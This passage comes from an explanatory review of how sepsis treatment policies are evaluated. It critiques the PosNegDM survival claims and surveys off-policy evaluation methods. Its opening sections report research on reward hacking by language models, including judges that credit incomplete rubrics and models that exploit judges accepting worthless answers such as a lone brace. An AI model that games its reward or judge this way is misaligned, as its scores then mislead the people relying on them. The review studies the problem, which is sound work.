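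Developers often train these with a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. When the reward model picked the best of n answers, the true score followed

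true score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new choices have moved from the original model's. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. α describes the early gain and β the later loss. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally led to better true scores.

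Independent errors like those in the example of 25 treatments would only have slowed the rise. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

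*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to answer medical questions. Each question had a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model judged which criteria an answer met. The researchers trained one copy of a model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the criteria, and the stronger judge agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

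This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The researchers could not have told from the weak judge's own scores that training should stop. The panel may make some of the same errors as the judges, and the researchers trained each configuration only once, but two larger models showed a similar rise in the share.

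Even with the strong judge, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 86% of questions when it was given the criteria, but preferred the original's on 78% when it wasn't. About 90% of the criteria's weight was on things an answer should contain, and little was on things it should avoid. The judge mostly applied the list correctly, but the list was incomplete, much like a patient record that includes blood pressure but not cardiac output.

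*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines which of a judge's errors a model will exploit first. The researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step.

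The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

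However, the researchers had first trained the model to produce these patterns. Without this training, the model produced such a pattern in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three comparison runs showed no exploitation. The evidence also comes from a single small model and 300 training steps.

### How much room does a sepsis policy have?

A sepsis policy chooses among 25 actions, far fewer than the almost unlimited number of answers a language model can write. In practice the choice may be narrower. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among the 25 actions in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. The model's probabilities were as concentrated as if it were choosing evenly among about seven actions. With seven options, the treatment chosen in the example at the start of this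 section would have a predicted risk of 5.3% rather than 4%.

Their system draws eight proposals from this model, and a second, frozen model picks among them by expected outcome. This limits the KL divergence to about 1.2 per decision, compared with about 10 per answer in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment. But the divergences add up over a patient's stay. The test patients averaged between nine and ten decisions each, so the limit for an average stay is about 11.5. KL divergence is a rough guide here, since Gao and colleagues found that different training methods reach the same gain at very different divergences.

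Exploitation in sepsis policies could plausibly be small. If the errors in the example had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chosen treatment would have a predicted risk of 8.4%, close to the true 10%. A policy that stays close to clinicians also has few chances to use unusual treatments that the classifier misjudges. Pei and colleagues found that staying close need not lower a policy's estimated value much. When they let the frozen model choose freely among all 25 actions, the estimated value was similar to that of the best-of-eight policy. But the free choices differed so much from the clinicians' that 91.8% of the weights used to compare the two hit a preset limit, compared with 47–48% for best-of-eight.

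This case is much stronger for treatments than for forecasts. PosNegDM's treatment choices closely match those of the clinicians who treated survivors, which leaves little room for harmful recommendations, at least for those patients. But its forecast consists of dozens of continuous values, and matching clinicians' treatments does not restrict them. When Tamboli and colleagues removed the action loss, the treatment choices no longer matched the clinicians', but predicted mortality remained low.

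Rare errors are also easier for PosNegDM's training to exploit. Lyu and colleagues' model had to produce a worthless answer before the judge could reward it, so rare patterns went unused. PosNegDM's training follows the gradient through the frozen classifier, so it can move toward an error without first coming across it by chance.

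## What do the published survival figures show?

The PosNegDM article reports that the model saved 97.39% of test patients, compared with 33.4% for the Decision Transformer and 43.5% for behaviour cloning. These percentages come from applying the frozen mortality classifier to states forecast by a model. Nobody treated a patient with any of the three policies. Tamboli and colleagues also report results for versions of PosNegDM with different loss weights, which give some idea of where the predicted survival comes from.

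### How the test counts deaths

Tamboli and colleagues set aside a random 30% of their trajectories for testing. Of these 5,884 patients, 563 (9.6%) died. For each patient, the researchers gave the model the recorded state from each of the last ten time windows and had it forecast the next state. The classifier then labelled each forecast as alive or dead, and they counted the patient as a death if any forecast was labelled dead. They call this the step-by-step method and the result "mortality", but it is predicted mortality, which the table gives separately for patients who actually lived and those who actually died.

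| Measure | PosNegDM | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mortality, all patients | 2.61% | 56.5% | 66.6% |
| Predicted mortality, real survivors | 2.5% | 57.5% | 68.2% |
| Predicted mortality, real deaths | 3.6% | 46.7% | 51.5% |
| Same action as clinicians (survivors) | 94.6% | 95.1% | 94.3% |

Taken literally, the published figures mean that 133 of the 5,321 patients who survived would have died under PosNegDM's decisions, and 543 of the 563 who died would have survived. Tamboli and colleagues read the figures this way, writing that 96.4% of the patients who died under their physicians' care survived with the model's decisions.

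Given how the test works, it is very hard to believe that PosNegDM could save this many patients. Every forecast starts from a recorded state, so a treatment chosen in one window has four hours to work and does not affect the next forecast. Some of these patients were within hours of death in their last windows. PosNegDM would have to reverse the decline of nearly all of them in four hours by adjusting fluid and vasopressor doses.

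Overly optimistic forecasts are a more likely explanation, and the classifier's reported accuracy of 96.7% supports this. If that figure comes from one prediction per patient in the test set, the classifier identified at least 66% of the deaths from recorded states. It identified 3.6% from PosNegDM's forecasts, even though it had up to ten chances per patient.

The forecasts also predict actual outcomes poorly. They match the outcome for 88.5% of patients, while predicting survival for everyone would match it for 90.4%. A policy that changed outcomes would lower this match, but for survivors PosNegDM mostly chose the same treatments as the clinicians. The article doesn't report how often it did so for patients who died.

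### One classifier as trainer and judge

One of the journal's reviewers raised the main objection to these figures before they were published. The reviewer pointed out that a model with the classifier in its loss function should be expected to beat models without it when the same classifier calculates mortality. The reviewer considered this crucial because lower mortality seemed to be the framework's main advantage. Tamboli and colleagues' replies to the reviewers are available with the accepted manuscript.

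Tamboli and colleagues replied that they had trained the classifier independently, using only the training set, and applied it to all three policies in the same way. They argued that it therefore "does not confer an advantage" on PosNegDM.

This answers the same reviewer's separate concern that information about the test patients might have leaked into training, but not the objection to evaluating PosNegDM with the classifier used to train it. Training repeatedly adjusted PosNegDM's forecasts to raise the classifier's score, including wherever the score was wrong. Suppose the classifier overestimates how much a low lactate improves survival. PosNegDM can learn to forecast low lactate for everyone, which lowers its predicted mortality. The baselines had no such training, so they gain nothing from the error. Testing on new patients doesn't remove this advantage, because the model shifts their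 forecasts in the same way.

In another reply, the researchers note that they calculated mortality from forecast states, which differ from the test data used to validate the classifier. They seem to offer this as reassurance, but it means that the classifier's 96.7% accuracy, which describes recorded states with known outcomes, doesn't apply to the mortality figures. When a model forecasts the result of a treatment that a patient never got, there is no outcome to compare the forecast with.

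Predicting survival for everyone would reach 90.4% accuracy, which also makes the classifier's accuracy less impressive. Removing two thirds of the errors left by that baseline is still an achievement, if the figure is sound. The reviewer called the accuracy "almost unnaturally high" and asked how it compared with similar work. Tamboli and colleagues answered that no comparison was possible because they were the first to propose the mortality classifier. But Peng and colleagues, whose paper they cite, had already trained a network to predict death from a single window, with an accuracy of 73.1%.

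According to the reply, the researchers also used batches with equal numbers of both classes. It is unclear whether the test data were also balanced. If they were, guessing would score 50%, and 96.7% would be extraordinary for a prediction from four hours of data.

Leakage is one possible reason for such a high figure, because the article lists the length of the intensive care stay among the input features. But the list may just be loosely worded. Raghu and colleagues, whose group developed the preprocessing that PosNegDM uses, do not mention length of stay when they describe the state.

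### Ten chances to count as dead

Counting a patient as dead after one "dead" label in ten forecasts can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 3.3% of survivors' states as dead. This is its overall error rate, used here because the article doesn't give the false-alarm rate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten windows is

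1 − 0.967¹⁰ = 28.5%

A patient's successive states resemble each other, so false alarms probably cluster in the same patients, which would make the true figure lower. If they clustered completely, the figure would be 3.3%.

Solving the same formula in reverse gives the number of forecasts the classifier must have labelled as deaths to produce the published figures for survivors.

| Policy | Survivors counted as dead | Forecasts labelled dead, if independent |
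|---|---|---|
| PosNegDM | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Behaviour cloning | 57.5% | 8.2% |
| Decision Transformer | 68.2% | 10.8% |

So the Decision Transformer's disastrous result may need only about one bad label in nine forecasts. Clustered errors would require more.

The article does not report a figure for the clinicians, calculated by the same rule from the recorded states. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 3.3%, the rule would count about a third of all test patients as dead under the clinicians' care, although only 9.6% died. Without the clinicians' figure, readers cannot tell how much of the baselines' 56.5% and 66.6% comes from the counting rule alone.

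Tamboli and colleagues also use a second method, which they call complete-trajectory. The model starts from a patient's first recorded state and generates ten actions and states in a row, so each forecast builds on the earlier ones. Again, one "dead" label counts as a death. For a version of PosNegDM trained without the survival loss, predicted mortality is 60.41% by the step-by-step method and 10.29% by this one, an almost sixfold difference with the same model and classifier. The lower figure is close to the real death rate, but this may be a coincidence, because the article doesn't report whether the predicted deaths were the patients who died. It also doesn't give complete-trajectory figures for the two baselines, so the headline comparison exists only for the step-by-step method, which predicts more deaths.

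With all three losses, the complete-trajectory figure is 0.18%. Of five training runs with different random starting points, three gave 0.18% and two gave zero. These results look like one patient in about 560 rather than 11 in 5,884, so this test may have used a smaller group. However, some other entries in the article's tables don't fit a group of that size.

### Baselines that lose the survivors

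The two baselines chose the same action as the clinicians in about 95% of the survivors' windows, but the test counts most of those survivors as dead. Tamboli and colleagues explain that copying clinicians is not enough because any incorrect action in a trajectory can lead to death.

This cannot be the whole explanation. The Decision Transformer departed from the clinicians' treatment in 5.7% of windows. Each patient has at most ten windows, so 100 survivors have at most 57 departures. Even if every departure were fatal and no patient had more than one, only 57 patients would die, but the test counts 68 deaths. The test therefore recorded deaths for at least 11 of every 100 survivors even though the Decision Transformer matched the clinicians' treatment in every window. For behaviour cloning, the same calculation gives at least 8 in 100. The real numbers are probably much higher, since a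 change of one dose level in one window would rarely kill a recovering patient.

The baselines also lose a larger share of the patients who lived than of those who died: 68.2% against 51.5% for the Decision Transformer, and 57.5% against 46.7% for behaviour cloning. If the labels reflected how sick these patients were, the order should be reversed. Patients who died may have had shorter records, with fewer windows that could be labelled "dead". If the classifier labelled 10.8% of the Decision Transformer's forecasts as dead in both groups, ten windows per patient who lived and about six per patient who died would produce roughly the percentages reported. But equal rates in both groups would mean that the labels didn't distinguish patients who died from patients who lived.

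It is unclear why the classifier labels so many of these forecasts as dead, but class balancing may play a part. A model trained on squared error forecasts an average of the possible next states, so it can produce in-between values that no real patient has. The artificial deaths in the classifier's training data have similar values, so the classifier may have learned to associate such values with death. This is conjecture, and the 10.29% in the complete-trajectory test is evidence against it, because those forecasts are also averages.

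More basically, it is unclear where the baselines' next states came from. Decision Transformers and cloned policies usually output only actions. In the article, Tamboli and colleagues call the ability to forecast states a crucial difference between their model and the Decision Transformer. In one reply, they write that the baselines predict the next state with high accuracy, but the percentages they give, 95.1% and 94.3%, are the action accuracies. Neither the article nor the instructions in their code repository explain how the baselines' next states were generated.

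The two baselines have different predicted mortality, so the test can't have used the recorded next states for them, because their actions would then have had no effect on the result. It probably didn't pass their actions through PosNegDM's own state predictor either. The survival loss had already trained that predictor to forecast states the classifier scores as healthy, so the baselines' figures would probably have been low too. Most likely, each baseline had its own state output, trained without the survival loss. The version of PosNegDM without that loss is a model of this kind, and its figure of 60.41% lies between those of the two baselines. If so, the headline comparison mostly shows the effect of the survival loss on the forecasts and gives little evidence about which policy treats patients better.

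ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the same hospital database, gives a rough idea of how much fluid and vasopressor decisions could matter. It groups patients' conditions into 716 states and estimates, from about 17,000 patient records, how likely each treatment is to lead from one state to another. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) calculates that, in this simulator, 12.5% of patients die under the best possible policy and 36.7% under the worst.

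PosNegDM's 2.61% mortality is below this range, and both baselines are above it. The comparison is rough because ICU-Sepsis counts deaths within 90 days and grouping patients loses detail. Gross also repeats the benchmark creators' warning that the benchmark should not guide medical practice. But deliberately choosing the worst treatments in the simulator only triples the deaths. The published figures imply a 25-fold difference in mortality between PosNegDM and the Decision Transformer, yet both agree with clinicians in about 94% of survivors' windows.

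### What happens when the loss weights change

Tamboli and colleagues changed the weights of the action loss (α), the state loss (β) and the survival loss (γ) one at a time, starting from the main setting of α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 1. The table shows some of their results.

| Setting | Same action as clinicians (survivors) | Predicted mortality, step-by-step | Predicted mortality, complete trajectory |
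|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | 94.6% | 2.61% | 0.18% |
| No action loss (α = 0) | 4.6% | 6.12% | 0.36% |
| Weak action loss (α = 0.3) | 94.0% | 6.07% | 0.63% |
| No survival loss (γ = 0) | 94.7% | 60.41% | 10.29% |
| Weak survival loss (γ = 0.1) | 94.3% | 5.21% | 0.49% |
| Stronger state loss (β = 0.5) | 93.5% | 6.33% | 0.40% |
| Strongest state loss (β = 1) | 92.8% | 10.02% | 0.67% |

When the policy is trained without the action loss, its agreement with clinicians is near chance, yet its predicted mortality is 6.12%, lower than the actual death rate of 9.6%. This figure is unlikely to measure the effect of treatment, because that would mean doses from an output layer that was probably untrained were safer than the care these patients received.

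Tamboli and colleagues point out that predicted mortality falls from 6.12% to 2.61% as the weight of the action loss (α) rises. Agreement with clinicians is not the cause, because it rises from 4.6% to 94.0% between α = 0 and α = 0.3 while predicted mortality hardly changes. Most of the fall comes at higher values of α, where agreement stays between 92.8% and 94.6%.

The survival loss has a far larger effect. Adding it at a tenth of its main weight cuts predicted deaths from about 3,555 to about 307, while agreement with clinicians changes by 0.4 percentage points. Only 563 patients actually died, so at least 2,680 of the roughly 3,250 predicted deaths it removes must be among survivors, whose recommended treatment hardly changed. Different treatment of the patients who died therefore cannot explain the drop.

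These results show that predicted mortality can fall by more than 90% with almost no change in how often the policy follows the clinicians of surviving patients, so it is a poor measure of treatment quality. Whether the survival loss made the forecasts too healthy has to be inferred. Part of the fall corrects an error, because some survivors had been counted as dead. But after the same training, almost all the patients who died are also counted as survivors, which looks like classifier exploitation. The article doesn't report the forecast error at each setting, which would help settle the question.

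The results for the state loss fit this explanation. A larger β penalises forecasts more heavily for departing from the recorded next state, and as β rises from 0.1 to 1, the classifier's predicted mortality rises at every step, from 2.61% to 10.02%. Agreement with clinicians also falls slightly, from 94.6% to 92.8%, but worse treatment is unlikely to explain the extra predicted deaths, because the version with 4.6% agreement has a predicted mortality of only 6.12%. Although 10.02% is close to the real death rate, the article doesn't report it separately for survivors and patients who died, so it is not evidence that the forecasts had become accurate.

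Chance is unlikely to explain any of the large differences. Over five runs with different random starting points, the step-by-step figure ranged from 1.89% to 2.61%, averaging 2.29%. The headline result equals the highest, and so least favorable, of the five, which means Tamboli and colleagues did not pick a lucky run. Nor did they pick the most favorable weight for the survival loss, since γ = 0.5 gives 2.32%. The reviewer had asked for repeated runs and, if possible, different training and test splits, but the reply provides only the repeated runs. These show that the procedure gives stable results, but they don't rule out an error in the classifier, because training could lead to the same error in every run.

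### Do the inputs reveal the treatment?

Agreement of around 95% with clinicians is surprising, given 25 possible actions and the lack of consensus on how to balance the two treatments. Pei and colleagues' model for imitating clinicians was about as uncertain as an even choice among seven actions. A well-calibrated model that is right 95% of the time would be only as uncertain as an even choice among 1.4 actions at most. The studies used different inputs, so PosNegDM and its baselines may have had better information, or their inputs may have revealed the clinician's action they were meant to predict.

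Tamboli and colleagues list medications and fluid boluses among the inputs. In the preprocessing that Raghu and colleagues describe, the state for a four-hour window includes fluid intake. If a study takes the state and the action from the same window, the state already contains the fluid volume that the model is supposed to predict, so the model only has to sort it into one of five levels. Such a model would be useless at the bedside, because the volume would not exist until someone had chosen the dose. Sun and Tang avoid this problem by pairing each state with the treatment in the following window.

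PosNegDM's published algorithm would avoid it too, since it predicts the next window's action from the current state and action. The model could still do well by repeating the last dose, which is often right for patients whose treatment is stable. However, the article describes behaviour cloning as a direct mapping from state to action, and cloning has the highest agreement of the three.

Gross trained a neural network to achieve the best possible survival in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, then measured how much its decisions depended on each of 47 inputs. The most important input in 93.4% of states was the fluid volume over four hours, which Gross describes as the dose from the previous window. Gross warns that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust whatever the patient was just given, with little regard for how well the patient's organs were working. The policy performed perfectly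 in the simulator, so such a weakness could not be detected from its survival figure.

Gross's network learned from an optimal policy in a simulator, not from clinicians, so the finding doesn't prove that PosNegDM or its baselines work this way. It does make it reasonable to suspect that they do, and a test without the treatment variables could confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The argument that the baselines' death counts are impossible holds either way, because it depends only on which actions the baselines chose in the test.

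### The figures in later work

Tamboli and colleagues published their article in the *IEEE Journal of Biomedical and Health Informatics* in 2024. The abstract for a presentation of the project at Purdue University, *Sepsis Treatment* (2024), repeats the claim that PosNegDM saves 97.39% of patients. It mentions that a mortality classifier guides the treatment decisions, but not that the same classifier produced the survival figure. Gross cites the article in a list of work on reinforcement learning for sepsis but does not discuss its results. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or critique, so the clearest public statement of the problem is still the reviewer's question in the correspondence attached to the manuscript.

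## What can past patient records say about a new policy?

The PosNegDM test replaced real outcomes with a classifier's labels. Hospital records include real outcomes, but only under the treatment clinicians gave. *Off-policy evaluation* uses those records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy. One approach gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. Another fits a model of the expected return, and a third combines the two.

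All of these methods need records of the treatments that the new policy would choose, and a patient state that includes everything that influenced both the clinicians' decision and the outcome. According to *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), no statistical test can confirm the second condition, so researchers have to judge it from knowledge of the disease.

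### Reweighting the patients

*Importance sampling* gives each recorded patient a weight. If b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians choose action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the new policy's probability, the weight of patient i is a product over all of that patient's windows:

w_i = ∏ π(a_t|s_t) / b(a_t|s_t)

The plain version multiplies each patient's return G_i by the weight and averages over all patients. *Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead:

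V_WIS = Σ w_i G_i / Σ w_i

This introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns. The unweighted version has no such limit. On sepsis records where the true value had to lie between −100 and 100, Gottesman and colleagues got unweighted estimates that were too large by many orders of magnitude.

In the earlier example of 100 patients in the same state, 80 of the 90 who received treatment A survived, as did 5 of the 10 who received B. Suppose a new policy chooses each treatment half the time. Each patient who received A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each patient who received B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimated survival under the new policy is 69.4%, compared with 85% under the clinicians. The ten patients who received B account for half of the total weight in that estimate.

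The *effective sample size* measures this concentration:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here it is 36, so the estimate is roughly as uncertain as an ordinary average over 36 patients.

The method also needs accurate values of b, which researchers have to estimate, usually with a cloned policy. Because the weight is a product, small errors in b compound. If the clone's probability is 10% too low in each of ten windows, the patient's weight is about 2.9 times what it should be. Reweighting cannot correct for any unrecorded reasons why clinicians chose B.

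### How quickly the matches run out

Many learned policies are deterministic, so they always choose the same action in a given state. Under such a policy, a patient has a weight of zero if the clinicians chose a different action in even one window. The table shows how many of the 5,884 patients in the PosNegDM test set would have a weight above zero, assuming that each had ten windows and that whether the policy and clinicians agree in one window is independent of the others.

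| Agreement with clinicians per window | Chance of agreement in all ten | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 10.7% | about 630 |
| 94.6% | 57.4% | about 3,400 |

At 30% agreement, about the level of Peng and colleagues' kernel policy, a test set would need about 170,000 patients to yield one match on average. At 80%, the 630 matching patients would include about 60 deaths if they died at the test set's average rate. Even if those patients had equal weights, the 95% margin of error for the estimated death rate would be plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. At 94.6% agreement, it would be plus or minus one point.

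The large fluid trials found differences of one or two percentage points, so an estimate this precise is barely enough to detect them, and it is possible only for policies that rarely depart from what clinicians already do. PosNegDM may be such a policy, since its agreement with clinicians was 94.6% for survivors. If agreement was also high for the patients who died, Tamboli and colleagues could probably have estimated the policy's mortality from recorded deaths.

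In real records, agreement between clinicians and the policy is not independent from window to window, and the patients whose weight stays above zero are unusual. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 sepsis patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter record has fewer windows in which the clinicians and the policy can disagree. The researchers also tested the fixed policy closest to the clinicians, which always chooses their most common action in each state. Under that policy, 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged six windows.

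This selection can make a terrible policy look good. Under one weighted estimator, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared to outperform the physicians, the learned policy and random treatment. The estimate for that policy relied only on patients who never received either treatment, and clinicians leave patients untreated mainly when they are not very ill. In principle, severely ill patients who went untreated would get very large weights, which would correct the estimate, but the records contain almost none.

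Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that give some probability to several actions, so more patients have a weight above zero. The weights can still be very uneven. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned policies for antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, in stroke patients. For one policy, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 94, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was about 10¹⁵. The paper cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate.

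Researchers often cap the weights so that a few patients don't dominate the estimate. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then applies to a policy somewhere between the new one and the clinicians' own.

An estimate can also be poor when the effective sample size is large. Pei and colleagues point out that if the new policy is identical to the clone used to estimate b, every weight is 1 and all 500 of their test patients count in full. This would happen even if the clone poorly described what clinicians do.

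### Predicting the return instead

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) avoids the loss of patients by learning a function Q(s, a). This is the expected return if a patient in state s receives action a now and the new policy makes every later decision. On average, it must satisfy

Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ Σ_a π(a|s_{t+1}) Q(s_{t+1}, a)

The program starts with a rough model of Q, uses it to calculate the right-hand side for every recorded window, and refits the model to those targets. It then repeats the process with the improved model. In a patient's last window, the target is simply the final reward. Each round carries information about the outcome back by one window, so a record of 18 windows needs about 18 rounds. The estimated value of the policy is the average over patients' first states:

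V_FQE = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|s_i1) Q(s_i1, a)

The invented 67-year-old patient received a little fluid and a low dose of vasopressor, action (1, 1), in her third window. Suppose the new policy would have stopped the vasopressor and chosen (1, 0). WIS would discard her record, but FQE doesn't need any single patient to follow the new policy from beginning to end. It keeps her second window and uses the model's value for (1, 0) in the state she reached, a value learned from other patients who received that action. If this value is 0.90, the target for her second window is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.89.

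The model has to extrapolate for actions that clinicians rarely chose, and each further round carries any error back to earlier windows. The method also joins parts of different patients' records, treating patients in the same state as interchangeable. If the 48 measurements miss a difference in severity, the joined record describes a patient who could not exist.

Gottesman and colleagues show how large such errors can be, using a related method that calculates a policy's value from a fitted model of how patients change. They set rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. The clinicians' policy had a value of about 30, which is consistent with the 21% death rate. With stays of average length, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays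 of about seven windows instead of 13.

The policy also depends on how researchers define a patient's state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies chose the same treatment as the first policy only 26% of the time, and only 14% of the time with 200 groups. Some of these policies may be about equally good, but an evaluation that uses the same groups as the policy cannot show whether the grouping left out something important.

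Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the formula for a simpler alternative they call the direct method. It takes a Q function learned for the clinicians' policy and averages its values over the new policy's choices. This Q function is easier to fit because the records come from the clinicians' policy. But the result is the value of letting the new policy make one decision before clinicians take over again, not the value of following it throughout.

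### Combining the two

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with the model's prediction and uses the recorded outcomes to correct it. Riachi and colleagues give the formula, which works backwards from the last window:

V_DR(s_t) = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [r_t + γ V_DR(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions, and ρ_t is the ratio π/b for that single window. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the recorded result and the prediction.

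In the example of 100 patients, suppose a model predicts 90% survival with A and 80% with B, which is far too high for B. For the policy that chooses each half the time, it predicts 85%. Patients who received A survived slightly less often than predicted, and the survival rate of those who received B was 30 points lower than predicted. With each A patient weighted by 0.56 and each B patient by 5, these differences average −15.6 points. Adding that to 85% gives a corrected estimate of 69.4%, the same as with WIS.

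The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the clinicians' probabilities or the model's predictions are right, provided that the state includes everything relevant. When both are wrong, their errors can combine, and the correction can even push the estimate beyond what is possible. Pei and colleagues note that when returns lie between −1 and 1, a doubly robust estimate from a limited sample can fall outside that range. If survival scores 1 and death scores −1, an estimate of 1.2 would imply a survival rate of 110%.

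If the new policy is deterministic, the correction also disappears once clinicians choose a different action, because ρ is zero in that window and the estimate uses nothing recorded from then on. If the new policy agrees with clinicians 30% of the time, this happens to 70% of patients at the first decision, and their doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction.

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policy seemed better than the physicians' policy by a weighted doubly robust estimate. But that estimate was too optimistic because it relied on a model that was too optimistic, and the apparent advantage vanished when they used a weighted estimator without a model.

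Other combinations have the same limit. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) proposes an estimator that reduces variance by comparing each predicted value with the average of the earlier ones. But its formula multiplies the whole expression by the same cumulative weight, so a patient with a weight of zero still contributes nothing.

Comparing two estimators is a useful check. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* requires FQE and a capped doubly robust estimate to agree to within 0.02. They differed by 0.055 with the standard reward, which failed the check, and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding, which passed. A failure is a good reason to distrust a result, but a pass is weaker evidence that the result is right. Both estimates use the same description of the patient, so both can be wrong in the same way if it omits something.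 Also, when few patients received treatment that matches the new policy, a doubly robust estimate built on the FQE model will be close to FQE almost automatically.

### Random doses that score better than clinicians

Luo and colleagues tested how often such estimates are absurd. They used sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and compared ten policies: four from reinforcement learning, a supervised model trained to copy clinicians, and five naive policies, such as giving random doses or no treatment. They evaluated each policy using nine measures, 13 groups of patients, three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

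One of the rewards uses NEWS2, a bedside score of how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. In every window, the reward subtracts this score, scaled to between 0 and 1, and it subtracts another 1 if the patient dies. All returns are therefore zero or negative, and values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' recorded return was −4.39. The table shows the estimates for six of the ten policies. DQN and CQL are standard reinforcement learning methods, and CQL is designed to give low values to actions that are rare in the data.

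| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No treatment | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Copy of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Random doses scored better than the clinicians' treatment under WIS. Giving every patient the maximum dose ranked second of the ten policies under the doubly robust estimate, with a total penalty 96% smaller than the clinicians'. No treatment is that effective, and this one would have filled many patients' lungs with fluid.

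The policy that copies the clinicians gives the clearest evidence against the doubly robust estimates. Its true value should be close to the clinicians' recorded return of −4.39. The WIS estimate was −4.22, but the doubly robust estimate was −0.36. All ten policies, including no treatment, had doubly robust estimates far above the clinicians' recorded return.

DQN beat the clinicians on both estimators, and a researcher who had tested only DQN might have published that result. But DQN's choices rarely matched the clinicians'. Its F1 score, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.06, compared with about 0.3 for the copy of the clinicians. The ranking also depended on the reward. DQN was most often the best policy with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL was with an outcome reward. With a SOFA reward, the copy came first more often than any reinforcement learning method.

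Part of the problem was error in the estimates of the clinicians' probabilities. The errors were largest where the estimated probability was small, and small probabilities produce the largest weights. Luo and colleagues calibrated the estimates to try to fix this, but the largest weights grew, and some naive policies still scored above the clinicians with every reward.

These results come from one database and fairly simple models, and better models of the return might have produced more sensible doubly robust figures. With the outcome reward, the learned policies generally scored above the naive ones, so the study doesn't show that off-policy evaluation always fails. It does show that a score above the clinicians' means little until the same estimator has given low scores to obviously bad policies, a test that Luo and colleagues say researchers often omit.

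Simpler comparisons can fail the same test. Some studies plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, the plot forms a U, and the policy looks good. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for policies that recommend random treatment or no treatment. For vasopressors, the curves for the learned, random and no-treatment policies were indistinguishable. Severity of illness explains the shape, as it may explain Tan and colleagues' results. Patients who live tend to get lower doses, so their treatment is closest to that of a policy that recommends nothing.

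### When the outcome is itself a prediction

All these formulas work with any reward, so researchers can replace actual deaths with a classifier's predicted risk. Doing so gives narrower confidence intervals, because predictions vary less than a yes-or-no outcome. But the weights only determine how much each patient counts and don't correct errors in the predicted risk.

Suppose a new policy gives more vasopressor than clinicians usually do, and the records include 1,000 patients whose treatment matched it, all weighted equally. Of these, 120 died, the same 12% as under ordinary care. The drug raised their final blood pressure, and a classifier that doesn't take the dose as an input predicts an average risk of death of 8%. WIS gives an estimate of no benefit when applied to deaths, but of four lives saved per 100 patients when applied to predicted risk. A larger sample would only make that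 false result look more certain.

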